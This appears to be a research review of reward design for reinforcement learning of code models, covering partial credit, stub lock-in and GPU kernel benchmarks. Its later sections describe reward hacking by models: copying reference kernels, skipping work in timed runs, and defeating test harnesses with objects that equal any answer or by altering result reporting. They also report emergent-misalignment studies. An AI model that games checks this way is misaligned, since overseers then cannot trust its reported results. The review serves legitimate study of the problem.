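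They took an early checkpoint and found 392 problems on which all of its samples failed but a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, could write a correct solution. For each problem, they made one small update from the failed samples and measured whether the correct solution became more probable. On average, its probability barely changed. When they added a reworded copy of the correct solution to the failed samples, the probability of the original solution clearly rose.

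The total was so small because the effects of single-sample updates within one group largely cancelled. Some samples raised the probability of the correct solution and others lowered it.

Programs with a poor approach often had a high pass rate. One problem asks for a grid in which each cell holds the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. A brute-force program multiplied all the cells into one enormous number and divided it by each cell. It passed 84 percent of the tests before running out of time, and it scored higher than a program with a better approach but a mistake in it.

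To see how common this was, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs. It labeled a program helpful if a small fix would make it correct, and harmful if it used a different algorithm, was too slow or was fitted to the tests. In 57.4 percent of the 392 groups, training would have reinforced a harmful program while discouraging a helpful one. With other instructions or GPT-5.4 as the judge, the figure was between 21.5 and 41.9 percent. The exact rate is uncertain, but the problem appeared with every judge and set of instructions.

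The update test tracks the probability of only one text, written by another model, so it could miss an update that moves the policy toward a different correct solution. The comparison also favors the reworded copy, since training on a near-copy of a text will raise that text's probability. If the policy learned nothing from failed groups, the early lead must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from groups that already contained a success.

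### Magistral and DeepCoder

Two teams that trained strong code models also chose binary rewards. *Magistral* (2025), a report from the French company Mistral, includes a short trial with a 24-billion-parameter model. After 250 updates, the model trained on pass rates scored 2 percent lower on LiveCodeBench than the one trained on a binary reward, and its answers lengthened more slowly during training. The report suggests that partial rewards may give a false signal in favor of incorrect programs.

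Mistral's system discards groups of samples that all earn the same reward, and it discarded a third as much data with the pass-rate reward as with the binary one. So the binary run probably generated more samples to complete the same 250 updates. The trial doesn't show which reward would do better with equal compute, and a 2 percent gap in a single comparison could disappear if the trial were repeated. Mistral also kept some staging, giving 0.1 for an answer in the required format and another 0.9 if that answer is correct.

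In 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepCoder-14B, an open model trained on about 24,000 problems. According to The Decoder's *DeepCoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3 mini performance with a smaller footprint*, a program earned a reward only if it passed every test, or the 15 hardest when a problem had many. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* explains that the team gave no partial credit because the model could then earn reward by printing memorized answers to public tests or by handling only the easy edge cases.

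This is an argument about gaming, not an experimental result. A binary reward gives no credit for printing only some of the memorized answers, but a program that prints all of them still passes.

DeepCoder also had less need for partial credit because its starting model already solved 53 percent of the LiveCodeBench problems. Agentica, which built DeepCoder with Together AI, also filtered problems before training to keep their difficulty in a suitable range. This filtering makes mixed groups more common without rewarding any failed program.

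### Correcting the pass rate

*Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents VeRPO, a method that keeps partial credit but changes how much each test counts. Most tests in programming datasets are easy. On 53 percent of the problems in TACO, a programming dataset, Qwen3-8B's samples passed more than 90 percent of the tests at least four times out of five. Under an ordinary pass rate, the many easy tests outweigh the few hard ones.

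A test that every sample passes cancels out and does no harm, but easy tests cause problems when a few samples still fail them. Suppose a problem has nine easy tests, each passed by 90 percent of samples, and one hard test passed by only 10 percent. A program that passes all nine easy tests but fails the hard one has a pass rate of 0.9. So does a program that passes the hard test and eight of the easy ones, although the second result is much rarer.

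VeRPO divides each test's weight by the approximate number of tests with a similar pass rate. The nine easy tests then count for 1/9 each and the hard one for 1, so the first program scores 1 and the second about 1.89. VeRPO then multiplies each weight by e^(−αρ), where ρ is the share of samples that pass the test and α is a constant. With α = 1, the scores become 0.41 and 1.27. VeRPO also calculates a separate advantage for passing all the tests and adds it to the advantage for partial credit.

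The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-8B solved on four of the benchmarks, with up to four attempts per problem and feedback after each one. The first row is ordinary GRPO, and the second is VeRPO without its partial credit.

| Reward | HumanEval-Plus | BigCodeBench-Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (GRPO) | 91.23 | 43.32 | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Full success only (VeRPO) | 91.58 | 44.25 | 30.64 | 34.68 |
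| Pass rate only | 91.69 | 43.49 | 29.64 | 29.41 |
| Pass rate plus full success | 92.14 | 44.34 | 32.00 | 35.75 |
| Reweighted tests only | 92.31 | 45.18 | 31.14 | 37.62 |
| Reweighted tests plus full success | 93.14 | 45.69 | 33.07 | 40.44 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that partial credit can do harm unless the weights are right, but their results for the plain pass rate are more mixed. On its own, it did worse than GRPO on LiveCodeBench, Codeforces and the full version of BigCodeBench, and slightly better on the other two benchmarks. When they added the reward for full success, it beat GRPO on all five.

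A better comparison for that last result than GRPO is VeRPO without partial credit. VeRPO also gives a higher reward for solving a problem in fewer attempts, and this version already beat GRPO by three points on Codeforces. Adding the plain pass rate to it changed the five results by between −0.4 and +1.4 points. Adding the reweighted tests instead raised them by 0.9 to 5.8 points, with the largest gain on Codeforces. The published tables give no spread across runs, so only the Codeforces gain is clearly larger than the differences chance can produce. Computing the new weights adds only 0.1 seconds to each update.

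### Does the starting point explain the disagreement?

Partial credit may help a policy that almost never succeeds and add little once successes are common, which could reconcile these results, but the evidence is mixed. This explanation fits the early lead that Li and colleagues saw, VeRPO's larger gains on difficult problems, and the arithmetic of mixed groups. However, the starting success rates in the next table, which includes two studies from the section on setting scores, don't separate the positive results from the negative ones.

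| Comparison | Credit for | Solved before training | Gain over binary, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing and colleagues | Stages of failure, and speed | 11% | +4.6 |
| *Magistral* | Pass rate | About 23% | About −2 |
| Wang and colleagues, Codeforces | Pass rate | 23% | −2.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, Codeforces | Reweighted tests plus full success | 23% | +8.8 |
| Fu and colleagues | Tests passed before the first failure | 55–63% | +4.0 to +4.5 |
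| Ma and colleagues, code generation | Proof obligations plus a bonus | 66% | +22.5 |
| Ma and colleagues, annotation repair | Proof obligations plus a bonus | 67% | +1.5 |

(The starting figure for *Magistral* assumes that the trial began from the same checkpoint as Mistral's other experiments with a 24-billion-parameter model.)

The two results from Ma and colleagues are the clearest problem for this explanation. Both involved the same model, collection of programs and type of reward, and the starting rates were nearly equal, yet one gain was 15 times the other. The two results on Codeforces differ by 11 points with the same starting model.

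There is also no positive result with a binary control for a policy that starts near zero. The rise from 3.1 percent could have been an example, but Ma and colleagues report no control for it. In the star-graph experiment from the first section, the policy did start at zero, and denser signals didn't help at all.

The size of the last step in the reward may matter as much as the starting point. Suppose a group of eight contains one correct program, three near misses that pass 90 percent of the tests, and four that pass none. If the reward is the plain pass rate, GRPO gives the correct program an advantage of +1.16 and each near miss +0.94. Training then reinforces each near miss almost as strongly as the correct program, even though the near misses may well be slow brute-force programs. Adding a bonus of 2 for full success, as in the proof experiments, raises the correct program's advantage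 to +2.38 and lowers each near miss's to +0.20. Neither the study by Li and colleagues nor the trial at Mistral combined a pass rate with such a bonus.

A bonus can't help when every sample fails, though. Partial credit can then help only if it ranks failures by how close they are to success. Proof obligations have an advantage over tests because a finished proof needs every obligation, and the verifier checks each one for all inputs. A test checks a single input, and a program can pass it with an approach that will never work in general. This could explain why credit for obligations did so well in code generation, but no experiment has compared it with credit for tests on the same task. Merely running is an even weaker sign that a program is close to success, and in one experiment, described in the next section, a credit of 0.2 for it made the model perform worse.

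One could test the starting-point explanation directly by sorting the problems by how often the untrained policy solves them, then comparing the rewards within each group. If the explanation is right, most of the gain should come from problems that the policy never solved in, say, 64 attempts. None of these studies reports its results this way. The closest evidence is Li and colleagues' count of solved training problems, which is discouraging for pass-rate rewards. Partial credit should have helped most on the roughly 820 problems that the binary run left unsolved, but the pass-rate run solved about 50 of them and failed on about as many that the binary run had solved.

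## How a policy settles at an early gate

A policy settles at an early gate when it learns to collect that gate's credit and mostly stops attempting the task. In one experiment, a credit of only 0.2 was enough to shift a policy toward producing stubs.

### A credit of 0.2 for wrong answers

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write programs in less common languages, such as Lua and Fortran. They normally used a binary reward, but made one change in a test that trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to write Lua. To see whether partial credit would help, they gave a reward of 0.2 instead of 0 to programs that finished without an error but printed the wrong output.

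The policy trained on 5,369 competitive programming problems from the website Codeforces, with 32 samples per problem. The table gives the percentage of fully correct programs on 105 held-out Codeforces problems and 499 problems from LiveCodeBench.

| Training reward | Held-out Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | Not reported | 11 |
| Binary | 24.8 | 23.0 |
| 0.2 for wrong output, first run | 13.3 | 18.6 |
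| 0.2 for wrong output, second run | 15.6 | 20.2 |

On Codeforces, the runs with partial credit finished 9 and 11 points behind the run without it. Five of the 105 problems are very easy, such as adding two integers. If every model solved those five, the success rate on the other 100 was 21 percent without partial credit and 9 and 11 percent with it.

The LiveCodeBench gap is weaker evidence. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues published 15 other binary runs, some with different group sizes or sampling temperatures, and all 16 scored between 19.4 and 23.0 percent. One of the two partial-credit runs scored below that range, but the other scored within it.

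During training, average reward from partial credit rose faster than average reward from full success. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues read some outputs, they often found answers that announced a "draft" and then gave a program that ignored the problem. Some of these programs only printed a fixed string such as "0". Announcing a draft earned no reward, because the judge runs only the code. The phrase may have spread because a language model is more likely to write a trivial program after announcing a draft.

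The paper doesn't give the share of outputs that were stubs. The policy clearly kept solving some problems, since both runs ended well above the untrained model's 11 percent on LiveCodeBench. Most likely, it printed stubs for some problems and attempted others, as the break-even rule would predict.

The same model learned without partial credit even when its initial success rate was much lower. Before training, it wrote a correct Fortran program in only 0.09 percent of samples (158 of about 172,000). With 128 samples per update, that is one success every eight or nine updates. The binary reward stayed at zero for the first several updates, but the policy's success rate on LiveCodeBench then rose from about 0 to 15 percent. The training prompts did include a paragraph of advice on Fortran.

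### Web pages that compile and stay blank

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write small web apps in React, a JavaScript library for building pages. In one run, the reward came only from the compiler and ESLint, a program that looks for likely mistakes without running the code. The compile rate on held-out prompts rose to about 74 percent, but the policy had learned to write apps that compiled and displayed a blank page.

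The published example is a response to a request for a crop rotation planner. It begins with a heading and two labeled number fields, then a button whose code turns into repeated words such as "all" and "code". It also leaves two quotation marks open. An open quotation mark would normally stop a compiler, so the compile check may have been too lenient. The ESLint check adds to the problem because it only subtracts points, and a program with little in it gives it little to penalize.

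This reward had no gate that checked the task itself. The Lua policy settled on the stub even though a success earned five times as much reward, whereas the web-app policy could not earn more than it got for blank pages. The blank pages therefore show the effect of a missing final gate more than a tendency to settle at an early one.

The full reward added the missing check by having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each program and score it from 0 to 10 on whether its syntax was valid, whether it did what the user asked, and how the page would probably look. With this judge, page quality improved along with the compile rate, which passed 90 percent in the best version. A second judge, which scored a screenshot of the page, further improved layout and spacing, but training worked without it.

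The screenshot judge could also lower the compile rate. When Yang and colleagues used it to assign blame to individual lines of code and gave those judgments full weight, the rate fell by 24 points between its peak and the end of training. They ran most versions only once, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

### A controller that kept running tests

Students in a 2026 reinforcement learning course at Stanford saw a more complete collapse in a small project on code repair. Their policy had only about 7,000 parameters and wrote no code. At each step it chose one of eight actions, such as editing the program, running the tests or stopping, and a frozen language model carried out the edits. An episode lasted at most 20 steps. The policy earned a reward of 1 if it stopped with all the visible tests passing.

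A second version of the reward added bonuses for intermediate steps. The policy earned 0.02 for running the tests after an edit, 0.05 for each test it fixed, 0.05 for adding a valid new test, and another 0.10 if that test exposed an existing bug. It lost small amounts for repeating an action or adding redundant tests.

All five runs with the bonuses ended with none of the 29 evaluation problems solved, while the policy trained with only the final reward solved about 74 percent. Four of the five bonus runs had solved 80 to 90 percent of a smaller set early in training, so the policy found a good strategy before it moved to a worse one. By the end, it was running the tests on 31 percent of its steps and stopping on only 4 percent. A policy trained with a penalty for using compute, and no bonuses, ran the tests on 8 percent of its steps and stopped on 19 percent. Episodes lasted 14.5 steps on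 average with the bonuses and 5.2 without them.

The policy earns no more bonuses once it stops, and once it repairs the program, new tests can no longer expose the bug. Before penalties, seven tests that expose a bug earn 1.05, slightly more than a finished repair does. The students had already limited the bonus for running tests to the first run after each edit, but the policy still collapsed.

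The score of zero probably exaggerates the collapse. Choosing actions at random solved 48 percent of the problems, and the collapsed policy still chose fairly randomly during training. But in the final evaluation it seems to have always taken its most probable action, so even a slight preference for running the tests would have made it run them almost every time.

This failure also depends on repetition. A single program can collect the credit for running only once, so the stub needs a different explanation.

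### Why no update leads away

In the earlier example, an honest attempt succeeds 5 percent of the time and crashes 40 percent of the time, and a wrong answer earns a credit of 0.2. At first, most groups of eight contain no success. In those groups, programs that run score above programs that crash, and GRPO's normalization makes the 0.2 credit count as much as a full reward would. The stub always runs, while honest attempts often crash, so training makes the stub more probable.

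The table shows how, as stubs become more common, the chances change that a group of eight would contain at least one crash, at least one success, or only equal scores.

| Share of samples that are stubs | Groups with a crash | Groups with a success | Groups with equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 34% | 1% |
| 50% | 83% | 18% | 13% |
| 90% | 28% | 4% | 69% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.4% | 96% |

The push toward the stub weakens, but the evidence against the stub also disappears. Once every sample is a stub, all the scores are equal and learning stops. *ExTra* (2026) proves that this happens whatever the shared score is, so a policy that always earns 0.2 learns nothing, just like one that always earns 0.

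A policy that still makes an occasional attempt may not escape either. In a group of seven stubs and one real attempt, GRPO gives the attempt an advantage of −2.65 if it crashes, 0 if it prints a wrong answer, and +2.65 if it succeeds. Attempts therefore become more probable, on average, only if they succeed more often than they crash, and in this example they crash eight times as often as they succeed.

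Reducing the credit doesn't help at this point, because GRPO's division cancels its size. Judged by average score, one success for every four crashes would be enough to beat the stub, but under GRPO a policy whose other samples are mostly stubs needs one success for every crash. RLOO doesn't divide, so a crash gets −0.2, a success gets +0.8, and one success for every four crashes is still enough. A policy trained with GRPO may therefore be unable to stop producing stubs that it would have avoided if it had been slightly better at the start.

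Rare outputs can also disappear even when they score as well as the common ones. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a small simulation with three equally correct answers. Chance differences in sampling grew until, by update 299, the policy gave almost all its probability to one answer. The other two were sampled too rarely to recover. Honest attempts at a hard problem are more vulnerable, since most of them score the same as the stub or lower.

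### A complete lock-in

Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, describes a training run that ended with equal scores within every group. A 3-billion-parameter model had to read documents over several turns and then answer a question. An answer in the required format scored between 0 and 1, and anything else scored −2. The share of invalid outputs fell from 59 to 21 percent in the first 50 updates, then rose to 90 percent by update 100 and 100 percent by update 150. At update 200, the average score was −2.000, no group had a nonzero advantage, and the loss from the reward was 0.000.

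The policy settled at the lowest score on the scale, so no credit had attracted it there. Lock-in can happen whenever the samples being compared score the same, so a designer can't rule it out by giving the stub a low score. Dou compared only two samples at a time, which made equal scores more likely than in a larger group. When 90.5 percent of outputs are invalid, both samples in a pair are invalid 82 percent of the time, while all the samples in a group of eight would be invalid only 45 percent of the time.

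Many training methods include a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back toward the model it started from. The penalty still applies when all the scores are equal, so it could in principle bring back honest attempts. Dou's run had a KL penalty but didn't recover in its last 50 updates. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained without a KL penalty.

In another run, Dou avoided the collapse by adding a reward for each document the model read, based on how much the document raised the probability that a frozen copy of the model gave to the correct answer. This partial credit probably worked because the amounts varied from sample to sample, which kept the scores unequal. Credit for passing a gate can't keep scores unequal once every sample passes it.

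In *RLNVR* (2025), the model at first wrote eight varied outputs per group, but after about 100 updates it wrote eight copies of one bland text, a title followed by a link. In two published groups from partway through this change, the average reward stays at 0.36 while the highest falls from 0.48 to 0.38. The paper suggests that the model learned to write identical outputs because updates of zero are "safe", but nothing in the training rewards a small update. More likely, a text with a reliable, middling score displaced both worse and better texts, and learning stopped when only copies were left.

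A designer who watches only loss and accuracy can miss all this. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that both look stable while the updates no longer have any effect.

### When settling is likely

The risk is greatest when the policy rarely succeeds and often crashes, which happens when a weak model trains on hard problems. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives a similar condition for format rewards, which the model tends to exploit on problems where it seldom finds the answer but can easily produce the format. Verma describes the result as a format score that climbs to 1 while accuracy stays near zero. A later section describes Tan's comparable problem with templates that build in Dafny.

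*Kevin* (2025) gives an example from training models to write GPU kernels. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program instead of writing a kernel. These copies were probably the only samples in their groups with a positive reward, so GRPO reinforced them strongly. The developers switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model to prevent this. Unlike a stub, the copies passed every check, but they spread for the same reason.

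The size of the credit matters most before stubs dominate, while groups still mix crashes, wrong answers and successes. Jing and colleagues kept the credit for wrong programs small and saw no sustained collapse in their training curves, although their untrained model succeeded about as often as the Lua model did on LiveCodeBench. But their model was eight times as large, so the lack of collapse can't be attributed to the smaller credit alone.

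Whether a stub can reliably earn the credit also matters. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a model trained on the fraction of tests passed, with no extra reward for code that merely runs. In a manual check of 700 of its programs, only four printed a constant or a similarly empty guess. Under this reward, a program that always prints 0 earns credit only on tests whose answer is 0.

Too little variety among samples makes lock-in more likely under any reward. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) links this lack of variety to too much supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning starts. At the worst point of training, 85 percent of groups produced no update. Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare success, but they also contain more crashes, so the more common outcome stays the same. The Lua policy was trained with 32 samples per group and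 still settled on stubs.

### Plateaus that end without help

A flat curve doesn't always mean that the policy has settled. In the web-app experiments, the compile rate under ordinary GRPO with the judges included stayed near zero until about update 75, then approached 80 percent by about update 90, with no change to the reward.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a model that trained first on pass rates and then, after that reward soon stopped improving, on a binary reward. For about 450 updates it solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems, until it found the key strategy and its success rate rose suddenly. After the switch, partly correct programs received no reward, so training no longer reinforced them and the policy could keep trying different programs until a rare success appeared.

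Training on easier problems can also free a policy from a stub. The same parameters produce the answers to every problem, although the lock-in argument treats each problem separately. Practice on easy problems can therefore make attempts at a hard one succeed more often, even while the hard problem's own samples give no signal. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that, in training on a mixture of shorter and longer tasks with large gaps in difficulty, the policy's success rate on the next length stays near zero for a long time before the policy masters it quickly. The theorem doesn't include a credit for stubs, though, and shared parameters could just as well spread a stub from hard problems to easier ones.

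A policy that returns to honest attempts may later abandon them. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that Wu and Tang (2026) observed coding runs in which the policy went back to solving problems honestly for a while, but a hack took over when honest solutions earned too little reward.

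## When an output passes every gate and still misses the goal

An output can pass every gate, earn the full score and still not do what the designer wanted, because the last gate measures only part of the goal. This differs from a policy that settles on printing "0", which eventually fails a test and never earns the full score. A binary reward is no safer, because it depends entirely on the last gate. The experiments below concern the gaming of final checks in general, and none of them isolates staged scoring as the cause.

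### Copying the reference kernel

Each KernelBench task gives the model a working program written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and requires a GPU kernel that produces the same output faster. The prompt therefore already contains a correct answer, and a program that just calls PyTorch to do the work passes any correctness test.

The developers of *Kevin* trained models on 180 of these tasks. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored:

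0.3 + (PyTorch's running time / the kernel's running time)

A copy of the reference runs as fast as the reference, so it scores 1.3. A correct original kernel that takes twice as long scores only 0.8. An original kernel scores higher than a copy only when it runs faster than PyTorch, which already contains highly optimized kernels.

The 7-billion-parameter model from the last section copied the reference by repeating its code outright, putting the code inside an error handler, or writing a program that inherited the reference's method. According to the developers, models tend to game a reward when the task is too hard for them, because the copies are then likely to be the only samples that score. In a group of 16 with one copy and 15 failures, the copy's advantage is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26.

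Credit for earlier stages would hardly have changed this. If seven of the 15 failures had compiled and earned 0.2 each, the copy's advantage would have fallen only to 3.7. When the developers tried rewarding kernels that compiled or ran, the model began to write kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. Their final score gives no such credit, which removed that kind of gaming but not the copying.

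QwQ-32B, the stronger model the developers switched to, gamed the reward more subtly. On tasks that chain several operations, it wrote its own kernel for the simple ones, such as taking a maximum, and left the compute-heavy ones, such as convolutions, to PyTorch. The developers responded by giving a reward of 0 to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators.

That ban probably mattered more than the stronger model, because the incentive to copy remained. After training, an average series of eight attempts produced a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch on only 15 percent of the 100 test tasks. On the other 85 percent, a copy would still have outscored the best kernel the model wrote itself. The ban also rejects programs that sensibly leave one operation to the library, as the developers of iCoder found on the same benchmark. The paper gives no rates of gaming before or after either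 change, so how well they worked is unclear. The measured speedups hold only for the fixed input sizes in each task and for one type of GPU.

The developers found a way to reward near misses without stage credit. Many failed kernels needed only one small fix, but they scored 0 when the model had a single attempt. The final version gave the model four turns, and each turn earned its own score plus 0.4 times the next turn's score, 0.16 times the one after, and so on. A kernel that failed to compile but led to a correct one scoring 1.3 on the next turn earned 0.52, while an incorrect kernel that compiled earned nothing if no later turn produced a correct one.

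Whether trained with one turn or several, the model found a correct kernel for 82 percent of the test tasks within 16 series of attempts, up from 56 percent before training. But its best kernels averaged 1.10 times PyTorch's speed after training with several turns and 0.85 times after training with one.

### Correct kernels that save almost no time

In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call replacing only the easy operations "lazy optimization." Their models write kernels in Triton, a language based on Python. An earlier system, AutoTriton, gave a reward of 0 to any program that lacked the marker declaring a Triton kernel, but a program could still declare a kernel and never call it. About 10 percent of the released AutoTriton model's programs on KernelBench's first level still gamed the benchmark.

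Liu and colleagues therefore check what a program does when it runs. Their software records which Triton kernels start on the GPU and marks the program as incorrect if none do. It runs each program in both PyTorch's training and evaluation modes, because some programs had skipped the real computation in one mode. Without this check, training stopped improving after about 50 steps.

A kernel can start and still do nothing useful. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes six kinds of hack that appeared in training, including a kernel that copies its input unchanged, one that combines the data with values that don't change it, and one whose result the rest of the program never uses. All three would pass a check that tests only whether a kernel starts.

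Lazy kernels need a different remedy because they do some real work, though very little. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model's kernel accounted for 0.014 percent of the program's GPU time, while a more thorough rewrite accounted for 86 percent. The original reward encouraged lazy kernels. A correct kernel earned 1 plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3. Suppose a lazy kernel always works, with a speedup of 1.0, while a thorough rewrite gives 1.3 when it works and scores 0 when it doesn't. The lazy kernel earns 2.0 every time and a working rewrite earns 2.3, so attempting the rewrite has a higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than 87 percent of the time.

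Liu and colleagues added the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels to the reward. The lazy kernel still earns about 2.0, but the rewrite now earns 3.16, which lowers the required success rate to 63 percent. They also dropped training samples when that share was 30 percent or less and kept only some of those between 30 and 40 percent.

The new term could itself be gamed, since a slower kernel takes up a larger share of the time. The speed term doesn't always prevent this, although Liu and colleagues argue that it does because it naturally dominates. If the model replaces an operation that takes half of the program's time with a kernel that takes twice as long, the whole program takes 1.5 times as long, so its speedup is 0.67. The kernel's share of the time is also 0.67, and the total reward is 2.33, more than the lazy kernel earns for leaving the speed unchanged.

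The trained models did produce faster kernels. The table shows the percentage of samples on KernelBench's second level that were correct and reached a given speed. The baseline in the last column is PyTorch with its compiler switched on, which is stronger because the compiler merges operations automatically.

| Model | At least as fast as PyTorch | At least 1.2 times as fast | At least 1.2 times as fast as compiled PyTorch |
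|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 30.6 | 9.2 | Not reported |
| Dr. Kernel, 8 billion parameters | 46.0 | 20.0 | 0.8 |
| Dr. Kernel, 14 billion parameters | 49.2 | 25.6 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.7 | 28.6 | 3.6 |

AutoTriton's results fall by more than two-thirds when the requirement rises from matching the baseline's speed to running 1.2 times as fast, while the larger Dr. Kernel model's results fall by about half. Nearly all the larger gains disappear when the baseline is compiled PyTorch. The same happens to the two commercial models, so the training reward can't be the only reason. But a speedup over uncompiled PyTorch is a poor stand-in for the goal if the user would normally switch the compiler on.

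Timing measurements can also fail. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, describes coding agents that bypassed the timer, stored results between runs or altered the environment that measured them. One program did its calculation during the run that checked correctness and then did no work in the timed runs. The cause was a missing setting, so this may have been an ordinary bug, but a reward for speed would still have reinforced it. The benchmark now runs programs in a protected environment, checks them several times on random inputs, and clears the GPU's cache before every timed run.

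### Test suites that let wrong programs through

On ordinary programming problems, the last gate is usually a set of tests. If there are too few, an incorrect program can pass them all without gaming them. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted the tests in TACO, the programming dataset mentioned earlier. About 40 percent of its problems had five tests or fewer, and 27 percent had only one.

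To see how many errors such tests miss, Ye and colleagues had language models of different sizes write wrong solutions. TACO's own tests caught 89.3 percent of them. The effect of the missed errors depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose 10 of every 100 samples are correct. About 10 of the 90 wrong ones would pass, so about half of the samples that earn full reward would be wrong. If the tests caught 94.7 percent, about 5 wrong samples would pass and the share would fall to about a third.

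The share can also grow during training, because the policy repeats whatever earns reward, including mistakes the tests miss. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of wrong programs doesn't capture this growth.

Programs that are correct but slow cause a different distortion. Suppose a problem allows lists of up to a million numbers, and a program compares each number with every other. For a list of 1,000, it makes about a million comparisons and finishes almost immediately. For a million numbers, it makes about a trillion, which would take nearly three hours at 100 million per second. If every test uses a short list, this program gets the same reward as an efficient one and is probably easier to write, so the reward doesn't steer the policy toward the better algorithm. Ye and colleagues call such programs "slow positives" and argue that they harm training, but they don't measure that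 effect separately.

The Themis system writes better tests in three steps. A language model first writes a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules, such as a maximum list length. It then writes a second program that generates ordinary, extreme and difficult inputs. Finally, the software discards inputs that break the rules and runs a known correct solution on the rest to get the expected outputs. The language model therefore doesn't have to guess the answers, but any mistake in that solution would carry over into the tests.

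When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the programs, this worked for 92 percent of the problems, and the new tests caught 95.6 percent of the wrong solutions. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote them, the tests caught 87.3 percent, fewer than TACO's original tests did. To save compute during training, Ye and colleagues kept about 20 tests per problem. They chose tests that exposed wrong solutions, plus the longest inputs, which are the most likely to catch slow programs. The smaller set caught 94.7 percent, though this figure is too high if they used the same wrong solutions both to choose the tests and to grade them.

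Ye and colleagues then trained four models with each set of tests. The table gives their average score on LiveCodeBench and stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP.

| Model | Before training | Original tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.6 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 57.2 | 57.9 | 59.4 |

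(The published average for the first model with new tests is 56.7, but its three scores average 53.9.)

The new tests raised scores by 0.8 to 1.8 points. Any one of these gains could be chance, but all four scores rose. The gains are small compared with those the original tests produced in the two models that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, so models can still learn a good deal from tests that let some wrong outputs pass.

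Results were worse on KodCode, a set of synthetic problems. When Ye and colleagues trained the last model in the table on 10,000 random KodCode problems, its reward quickly rose to nearly 1 while its average score fell from 57.2 to 56.7. They attribute this to wrong programs that passed the tests, although easy problems would produce the same rapid rise in reward without much improvement in the score. Removing both the easy problems and those with too few tests raised the average to 57.7, and adding new tests to the remaining problems raised it to 58.8. Only the 1.1-point gain from adding tests is direct evidence about the tests.

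Weak tests may do more harm when the reward also depends on speed. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* describes a system that guarantees only five tests per program and gives programs that pass them all a higher reward for running faster. A program that omits a case the tests don't cover may run faster as a result, and would then receive a higher reward than a complete program.

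### Models that learn to defeat the tests

A policy can also pass tests by interfering with the software that runs them. Known methods include ending the test run before it records a failure, returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, and changing how the software reports results. Each earns full reward from a binary check.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns from such training. They first taught models about the exploits, either in the prompt or by further training on invented documents describing them. The models then trained on real coding environments from Anthropic's production runs. They learned to use the exploits and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) describes the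 effect as strong and consistent across evaluations, including tests of sabotage and of cooperation with malicious people.

Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute and reported it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They used four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS, and competitive programming problems whose test software had three known weaknesses. A model earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for putting its reasoning in the right format.

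When the prompt described the exploits with a request not to use them, all four models still learned to use them in most runs. When the models' only information about the exploits came from about 70,000 invented documents, both Olmo models learned to use them, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The wider effects were much less consistent. In the runs that relied on documents, Golechha and colleagues found that the Olmo models' average rate of misbehavior across six evaluations ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 percent. Most of the 12.8 percent comes from a single evaluation, which tests whether the model would frame a colleague and had a rate of 65 percent. The other five averaged about 2.4 percent.

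Other causes may also have contributed to some of the misbehavior. It rose slightly even in a control run with the exploits switched off. In two of the four models, exposure to the documents raised the rate of misbehavior before any reinforcement learning.

Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide range of coding environments with weaknesses. Both models discovered exploits without help, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. The habit of using exploits spread unevenly to some new tasks with a different structure. On unfamiliar tasks, the models often tried the first exploit that came up and then stopped. Misbehavior stayed near zero on the six evaluations from Anthropic's study, except that Kimi sometimes failed one of them both before and after training.

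Neither model is immune to emergent misalignment, since ordinary training on bad examples can produce it in both. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their models learned specific tricks rather than a general disposition. A reply to their post mentions several unpublished attempts that also failed to produce wider misbehavior, so the published studies may make the effect look more common than it is. Another reply quotes OpenAI researchers who ran two of the same evaluations on a model that seemed strongly reward-seeking. They found no misaligned behavior, though successful gaming was very rare during that model's training.

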